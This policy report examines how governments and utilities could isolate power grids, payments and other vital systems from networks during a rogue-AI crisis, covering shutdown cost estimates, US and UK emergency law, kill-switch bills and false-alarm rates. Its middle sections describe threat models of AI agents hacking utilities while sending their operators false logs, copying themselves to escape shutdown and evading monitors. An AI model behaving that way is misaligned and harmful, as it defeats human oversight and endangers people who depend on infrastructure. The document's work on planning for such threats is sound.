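American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) also warns that interruptions at data centres could put vital national functions at risk as government and infrastructure come to rely on AI. Lee argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its control networks. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring. None of these works counts how many utilities would stop if they lost their AI services, and the number may still be small.

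The effect of a cut depends on what the AI was doing. Suppose a grid operator uses a cloud model to forecast tomorrow's demand, usually to within 2 per cent. After a cut, staff fall back on last week's figures, which might be 6 per cent out. On a grid supplying 10,000 megawatts, they would need 600 megawatts of spare capacity instead of 200 to cover an error of that size. That would be expensive, but the grid could still supply power. If the model were also adjusting equipment from minute to minute, the cut could interrupt the service. Staff who had not done the work by hand for years would have to take over immediately.

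Cutting off cloud AI may disable the service that a partition is meant to protect. A utility might also lose its AI without any partition, because AI companies might switch off their own models in such a crisis, or a government might order them to.

Operators could run a model on their own computers instead, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to help it. But that would bring GPUs inside the boundary, and the control network would lose the advantage of having few of them. A small forecasting program on an ordinary processor would be safer than a general-purpose model, if it does the job well enough. For any service that needs a large model, the operator has to choose between going without it during a partition and keeping hardware that an intruder could use.

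### Paying without a connection

Shops normally ask the customer's bank to approve each card payment, so payments fail when the connection does, even if the shop and the bank are both working. In Sweden, where people use little cash, the central bank, the Riksbank, agreed with banks, card companies and retailers that people should be able to buy food, fuel and medicine by card during a loss of communications lasting up to seven days. They aim to make this possible by 1 July 2026.

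An offline payment works like this:

1. The customer puts a physical card in the terminal, which checks the chip's digital signature using keys already stored in the terminal.
2. The customer types a PIN, and the chip checks it without contacting the bank.
3. The terminal stores a record of the payment.
4. When the connection returns, the terminal sends its stored records and the banks move the money.

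When a shop takes a card payment offline, the bank can't check the balance, so the bank or the shop risks never getting paid. If 8 million people each spent 300 kronor a day this way, unapproved payments would reach 16.8 billion kronor in a week. The terminals also need electricity, so they would not have worked in Spain during the blackout. Many cards sign with RSA, one of the methods that Cloudflare's Prince has told people to replace.

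Seven days would have covered most of the outages described here, but less than a tenth of Iran's second shutdown in 2026, when services including card payments failed. In a longer outage, people would need cash or credit from shops that know them. Sweden's civil defence agency already advises households to keep some cash at home.

A cut can also stop companies from billing their customers. In May 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline found ransomware in its office network and shut its main pipeline for five days, although it had no sign that the attackers had reached the controls. CNN reported that the company was worried, among other things, that it could not bill customers. The Australian guidance lets operators leave billing out of their vital systems. That helps only if managers have decided beforehand to supply electricity they may not be able to charge for until later, and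 if the meters keep recording it.

### Multiplying digital output by days

Most published estimates of what internet shutdowns cost multiply the same kinds of inputs. *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016) covered 81 shutdowns in 19 countries. Brookings' *Global economy loses billions from internet shutdowns* lists the inputs as a country's GDP, the length of the shutdown, the population affected, the size of the digital economy, the extent of mobile use and a multiplier for knock-on effects.

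NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet outages, built an online calculator, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, based on this method and a similar one for African countries. NetBlocks describes the results as "rough estimates". The tool's most recent listed update, from November 2021, used data for 2020.

For a complete national shutdown, and leaving out the multiplier, the calculation is roughly

daily GDP × digital share of the economy × days lost.

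ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) applies a formula of this kind from Factnameh. The International Monetary Fund put Iran's annual GDP at $371.2 billion, or about $1,016 million a day, and an Iranian official put the digital economy at about 4 per cent of the total. The daily loss is therefore

$1,016 million × 0.04 = $40.6 million.

By mid-April Iran had been offline for 66 days in 2026, which gives about $2.7 billion.

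The formula counts all digital output as lost, and no other output. It therefore overstates digital losses in Iran, where many services kept working on the domestic network, and misses losses elsewhere, such as those of a factory that can't order parts. Quartz's *Governments blow billions by shutting off the internet* notes that West left out lost tax revenue, productivity and investor confidence. Nobody knows whether these opposite errors come close to cancelling out.

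### Where the minister's $35.7 million came from

A common figure for Iran's losses is $35.7 million a day, attributed in press reports to the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi. It comes from his statement on 26 January 2026 that the shutdown was costing the core digital economy 5 trillion rials a day and the wider economy, including side effects, about 50 trillion.

The dollar figures differ only because reporters converted the 50 trillion rials at different exchange rates. IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown* gave $34.5 million at the free-market rate. ASL19 got about $38 million at an official rate and $32 million at a free-market one. Baghishov (2026), in *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts*, gave $50 million. A figure of $35.7 million implies a rate of 1.4 million rials to the dollar.

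Some reports also mix up Hashemi's two amounts. Khaleej Times' *Iran official says businesses' internet access may be restored in coming days* contrasts a deputy minister's daily estimate of 4 to 6 trillion rials ($3 to $4 million) with NetBlocks' estimate of more than $37 million. The deputy's figure closely matches Hashemi's for the core digital economy, so most of the tenfold gap probably comes from counting different things.

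Hashemi's $35.7 million is close to Factnameh's $40.6 million, but the agreement is weak evidence that either number is right. Hashemi included side effects in the rest of the economy, while Factnameh counted only digital output. ASL19 says it is unclear how Hashemi reached his number. *No clicks, no revenue* (Abedi, 2026) reports that the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* called his figures fabricated, and that Iran has no standard way to measure its digital economy.

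Afshin Kolahi, of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, thought the total was about twice as high. He put direct losses at $30 to $40 million a day, and indirect losses at about the same again, for a total of $70 to $80 million. (*Iranians Have 'Become Poor' As War Shatters Already Reeling Economy* gives $80 million as the indirect part alone, but the remarks that ASL19 quotes make it the total.)

### How far the methods disagree

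The Internet Society (2025) tried to improve on multiplication with NetLoss, a statistical model that compares economic results across countries and years with the length of their shutdowns. Governments often shut down the internet during unrest, and the unrest also damages the economy. To separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the unrest, the model predicts shutdowns partly from elections and earlier shutdowns, assuming that these don't otherwise affect the economy. This assumption is doubtful for elections, since investors may wait for the result before investing.

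In one worked example, a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021 costs about $83 million. The calculation multiplies by 0.35, the share of India's shutdowns that year that were national or regional. It's hard to see why that share should affect the cost of a single total shutdown. Without it, the estimate would be almost three times as high.

Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* estimates that a shutdown costs a country with medium connectivity 1 per cent of its daily GDP, and a country with low connectivity 0.4 per cent. Statista's *Cost of internet shutdowns* reports that NetBlocks' calculator put the cost of one day without the internet in the United States at $7.3 billion, about 12 per cent of a day's output at the time.

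| Estimate | Country | Daily loss as a share of daily GDP |
|---|---|---|
| NetBlocks' calculator | United States | About 12 per cent |
| Factnameh's formula | Iran | 4 per cent |
| Hashemi's wider figure | Iran | About 3.5 per cent |
| Global Network Initiative | Medium connectivity | 1 per cent |
| Global Network Initiative | Low connectivity | 0.4 per cent |
| Internet Society's NetLoss | India | 0.03 per cent |

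Rich countries' greater dependence on the internet can hardly explain a 400-fold range. Even the same calculator gives unstable results. Statista reports $61 million a day for Iran in 2019, far more than NetBlocks' figure for 2026. Iranians had not become less dependent on the internet in the meantime, so the fall probably reflects changes in the exchange rate and other inputs. Kreitem, in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns*, describes the calculator's figure as a best effort that people can later compare with actual losses, and it seems fair to treat all these estimates that way.

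### Why a daily figure can't be scaled to months

All these methods count the eightieth day of an outage as costing as much as the first. For a short outage this probably overstates the loss, because someone who can't buy a coat on Monday may buy it on Tuesday. Over several months people also find other ways to work, like the traders who took trains out of Xinjiang.

But businesses run out of money. Hashemi said that Iranian internet businesses could survive for 20 days on average. Abedi describes a clothing seller in Tehran who laid off her workers after one week, closed her workshop and sold her sewing machines. She could not simply start again when the connection returned.

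Suppose a business earns $100 a day and has reserves for 20 days. If a shutdown lasts ten days, it loses $1,000. If the shutdown lasts 88 days, the business closes on day 20. If a replacement then takes a year to get going after the internet returns, the economy loses 453 days of earnings, or $45,300, rather than the $8,800 it would lose if the business had survived. Costs jump in a similar way when fuel or spare parts run out or certificates expire, so the cost of a ten-day shutdown is a poor guide to the cost of a ninety-day one.

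The estimates also cover only the loss of the public's internet, which a power company can leave running when it isolates its control network. The company would instead pay for extra staff, duplicate equipment and less efficient operation, and no public estimate of those costs seems to exist. If isolation caused a blackout, the cost would be easier to judge. Spain's main employers' association estimated that the Iberian blackout cost the country €1.6 billion, about 0.1 per cent of annual GDP. That is more than a third of a day's output, or roughly nine times the share that Factnameh's formula gives for a day without the internet. Isolating the control network could therefore be worth a large expense if it keeps the power on, but it could easily do more economic damage than shutting down the public's internet if it causes a blackout.

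### Harm that the estimates leave out

When NetBlocks launched its calculator, it quoted an Internet Society official as saying the tool could not quantify the harm to people from switching off the internet. GDP barely reflects deaths and delayed treatment, and hospital spending during a crisis can even raise it.

The Iberian blackout lasted less than a day, and reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to it. Some people died from candle fires or from the exhaust of generators running indoors. In September 2025 a firewall upgrade at the Australian telephone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls over about 13 hours. Officials linked deaths to the failure, although the calls themselves would have added almost nothing to GDP.

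Delays can do as much harm as a complete failure. In June 2024 ransomware disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals stayed open but could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they relied on type O, which is safe for most people, and supplies ran short nationally. Over the following months, the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations. One patient died unexpectedly during the attack, and King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death.

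## Who could order a partition, and how quickly

Cutting off a single system is easy, but someone has to decide to do it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Vermeer as saying that "you literally unplug a cable", but that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch because a shutdown costs them money and customers. A partition could also delay hospital treatment or cause a blackout, so managers may wait for the government to order it. Officials would then need the legal power to give the order, and they would have to give it before the agents reached the equipment.

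### Six ways to stop a runaway AI

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US authorities could cut the electricity to a data centre running an AI that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Cutting the power is the last of the paper's six escalating responses.

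| Rung | Action | Who has to act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | Its developer, or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
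| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the facility from the network | Carriers, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Someone misses a path, or the legal power is doubtful |
| 6 | Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

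They have in mind a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that someone can identify. In their example, a firm adapts a licensed model for hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. The model's developer doesn't control the adapted version, so can't switch it off.

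In a catastrophe, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The law matters more at an earlier stage, when isolating a grid would do the most good but the damage is still modest and officials feel bound to follow procedure.

The study covers only American law and agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent moves faster than officials can find it and issue an order. In the copying tests, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Even if a judge ruled within six hours, which would be remarkably quick, an agent could make 6 to 12 successive copies in that time.

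### Compelling companies to disconnect

The fifth rung, compelled network disconnection, resembles a partition in reverse, because it cuts off the AI's data centre instead of the systems that need protecting. A large data centre usually buys connections from several carriers. It may also connect to an internet exchange and have private links to cloud companies, and its tenants may have their own lines. Officials would have to identify all these companies, get an order to each one and check that each had obeyed. If eight companies each independently had a 90 per cent chance of complying within an hour, the chance that all eight would do so would be 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. If even one connection stayed up, the AI could use it to send instructions to copies elsewhere.

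Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for this rung as ill-suited, untested or both. If the companies don't act voluntarily, they think the realistic route is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) adds that getting a court order to disconnect a data centre from the grid could take long enough for an agent to copy itself.

Isolating a grid requires much less compulsion, because a utility can unplug its end of a link without the carrier's agreement. But American reliability standards require grid companies to supply live operating data to the organisations that coordinate them, so a utility that isolated itself on a false alarm could break those rules. It might want an order mainly to protect itself from blame.

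The Federal Power Act already allows such an order. If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order the owners of critical electrical equipment to take emergency measures, without notice or a hearing, for 15 days at a time. Breaking a reliability standard to comply with the order does not count as a violation. The emergency can be a malicious electronic act that threatens the grid's control systems. Lawyers might dispute whether an AI that nobody directed can act maliciously, but this power seems to fit a partition better than any of the powers over data centres. It covers only electricity, not water companies or hospitals.

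### Why cutting the power may not stop the AI

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Typically, batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards. If officials ordered the utility to cut the power, an AI could therefore keep running for days and learn that someone was trying to switch it off. Officials would also have to get the generators stopped. An operator willing to do that could shut down the computers instead, which is the fourth rung.

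The US government already uses emergency orders to move data centres onto their own power, but it does so to keep them running. Fortune (2026) reported that during a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright let grid operators tell data centres to switch on their backup generators, which left more electricity for other customers. Spotlight PA (2026) reported similar orders during that summer's heat waves.

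### The US president's wartime powers

The broadest American power over networks is Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control. The conditions for using it differ between radio and wire.

To shut down radio, which now includes mobile masts and satellite links, the president need only proclaim a national emergency or a "state of public peril or disaster". A rogue AI attack would presumably qualify. Congress added the power over wire in 1942, soon after the United States entered the Second World War, and it applies only if the president proclaims a state or threat of war. Fibre-optic cables almost certainly count as wire, but an attack by an AI with no state behind it may not count as war. The president would therefore have a stronger legal claim to shut down mobile masts, which carry emergency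 calls, than to cut a data centre's cables.

The president's legal authority could weaken as officials learned more about the attacker. If they suspected China, the president could proclaim a threat of war and use the power over wire communications. If they then found that the attacker was an AI acting alone, the grounds for that proclamation might disappear.

No president seems to have used section 706 to close part of the internet, so its reach is untested. It is unclear, for example, whether it covers a company's private network or the computers in a data centre. The section also gives the president no list of facilities to close and no means of closing them.

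Britain's emergency powers apply in peacetime as well as war. Under the Communications Act 2003, a minister can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to run a network if there are reasonable grounds to think this necessary for public safety, public health or national security. The company can object afterwards. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes further, letting ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious harm, including through the loss of energy, water or communications. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

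These powers would fit a rogue AI better than section 706 does, and the emergency regulations have a time limit. The powers might not be faster to use, because officials would have to draft the regulations during the crisis unless they had a text ready. Governments managed without such regulations even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they have had little practice at making them. The British government has also rejected calls for a kill switch for AI itself (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

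### The kill switch bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and cut off users. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order a company to do so after certain incidents. These include an AI interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

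The bill's orders would apply only to companies that offer others an AI system whose development cost more than $100 million in computing, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The secretary could not use the bill to partition networks, for example by making a carrier withdraw a route or a utility isolate its control room. An order would also not stop copies of the system running on stolen machines, since the developer can't switch those off.

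Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new session begins in January.

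Two related bills focus on overseeing AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities or security breaches (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. Both deadlines are far too long to warn a utility in time about agents as fast as those at Hugging Face.

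Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Gruetzemacher likewise finds that research on loss of control deals almost entirely with prevention. But one provision of the Kill Switch Act would help utilities by requiring the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services onto a backup system or an earlier model. A grid operator that relied on a commercial AI would need to make that move before anyone switched the AI off.

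### When officials don't know who is attacking

The RAND exercise described at the start tested how officials might choose among such measures. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour run, the players had to recommend to the president how to respond.

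In the first turn, nobody knew who was behind the attack, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. By the second, when the players learned that AI agents were responsible, the agents had started taking over factories.

In all four runs, the players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the best response in the second.

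The players listed measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating a power grid's control network also works against both human and AI attackers. Officials could therefore order it before identifying the attacker, as long as they had evidence that the grid was in danger.

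The players also wanted to know what to disconnect. They had no detailed list, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's official critical infrastructure sectors, which are far too broad for an engineer to use in deciding which connections to cut.

A small role-playing exercise like this is good for finding gaps. If players with this much experience don't know what to disconnect, either no list exists or it hasn't reached the people who would need it. The exercise can't show how often real officials would choose isolation, because nobody in the room would have to answer for a blackout. It also can't show how long officials would take to decide, because the designers scripted the week between the two turns. The designers also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

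### Abuse and false alarms

Critics object that a government able to disconnect networks in an emergency may use that power for its own ends, as Iran's government did against protesters. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that it is dangerously unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

Recent American cases give the objection some support. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so the models went offline worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The journal also summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that no coherent legal framework governs when the government should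 use such power. In another dispute, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off*.

Emergency powers over electricity can also expand. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility in May 2025 to halt the planned retirement of a power plant. The utility had chosen the closing date itself and might not have expected an emergency order to override it.

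A law could answer much of this objection by covering only vital systems. It could let officials order a utility to disconnect its control network, while forbidding them to block websites, close public internet providers or switch off mobile service. Such a power would be of little use to a government that wanted to silence protesters, because protesters don't communicate over utility control networks. In 2010, a Senate proposal for emergency cybersecurity powers drew complaints about an "internet kill switch". Its sponsors included a similar limit in their 2011 version, which expressly denied the president any authority to shut down the internet but never became law.

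The law would have to define vital systems narrowly. Telephone networks and banks are vital too, and a minister could order a mobile operator to disconnect its customers and claim that this protected the operator. The law could prevent this by covering the operator's management network but not the traffic it carries. It could also require a public report and make orders expire unless legislators renewed them.

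These limits would not prevent honest mistakes. Suppose that agents enter a utility's office network on one day in 10,000. An alarm catches 95 per cent of these intrusions, but also goes off by mistake on 1 per cent of ordinary days. The probability that any given alarm is real is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009,

or less than one in 100, and the utility would have nearly four false alarms a year. It could probably afford to close remote access each time, but not to cut its links to neighbouring grids.

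If the utility required a second, independent alarm of the same quality before full isolation, the probability that the danger was real would rise to about 47 per cent, and false isolations would happen about once in 27 years. But the pair would miss about 10 per cent of real intrusions, compared with 5 per cent for a single alarm. The second alarm would also help less than calculated if both reacted to the same router fault.

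Real monitoring of AI agents can be much less than 95 per cent effective. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's system missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Those attacks were designed to test the system, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary intrusions, but a utility shouldn't rely on an AI company to notice the danger first.

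OpenAI now requires its responders to pause an activity after an alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A utility could adopt a similar rule for its less important links, closing them after an alert unless someone finds an innocent explanation. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that AI chips could stop working unless they received an authorised signal every minute. A remote-access link could work the same way, and nobody would have to order it closed. But if the centre sending the signals failed, every link would close at once.

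An opponent could also use the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues in its headline that such a switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A forged order to isolate, sent to every utility at the same moment, could do harm. Control rooms would need a way to verify orders to isolate or reconnect without the public telephone network, such as codes on paper and a call back over a separate line.

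### What allies would have to agree beforehand

Many electricity grids cross national borders, but a government can only give orders to operators in its own country. Northern Ireland, which is part of the United Kingdom, shares a single electricity system with the Republic of Ireland. British ministers could order the operator in Belfast to isolate itself, but not the operator in Dublin. If the Belfast operator stopped sending live data without warning, engineers in Dublin would have to help balance the system without knowing what was happening in part of it.

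The two sides could agree in advance to leave the power lines connected and hold the flow between them to a fixed schedule, changing it only by telephone. They would need backup voice links and a way to confirm each other's identity, since an AI might imitate a familiar voice. They would also have to agree on what counts as proof that a network is clean. Otherwise, Belfast could rebuild its systems, reconnect too early and be infected again from Dublin.

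Other dependencies are harder to see on a map. A hospital may keep its records in another country's data centre, and banks need foreign networks to settle international payments. Allies could agree to keep a few essential services running for one another, or to store copies in the customer's country. The Brown study does not cover international coordination, and the American bills could not compel a foreign cloud company to keep a link open.

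Rivals also need some warning, because a country that suddenly isolates its power and military networks could look as if it were preparing for war. RAND's players suggested setting up a private channel to China beforehand, so that officials on both sides would know whom to call and could discuss the threat before either had to act.
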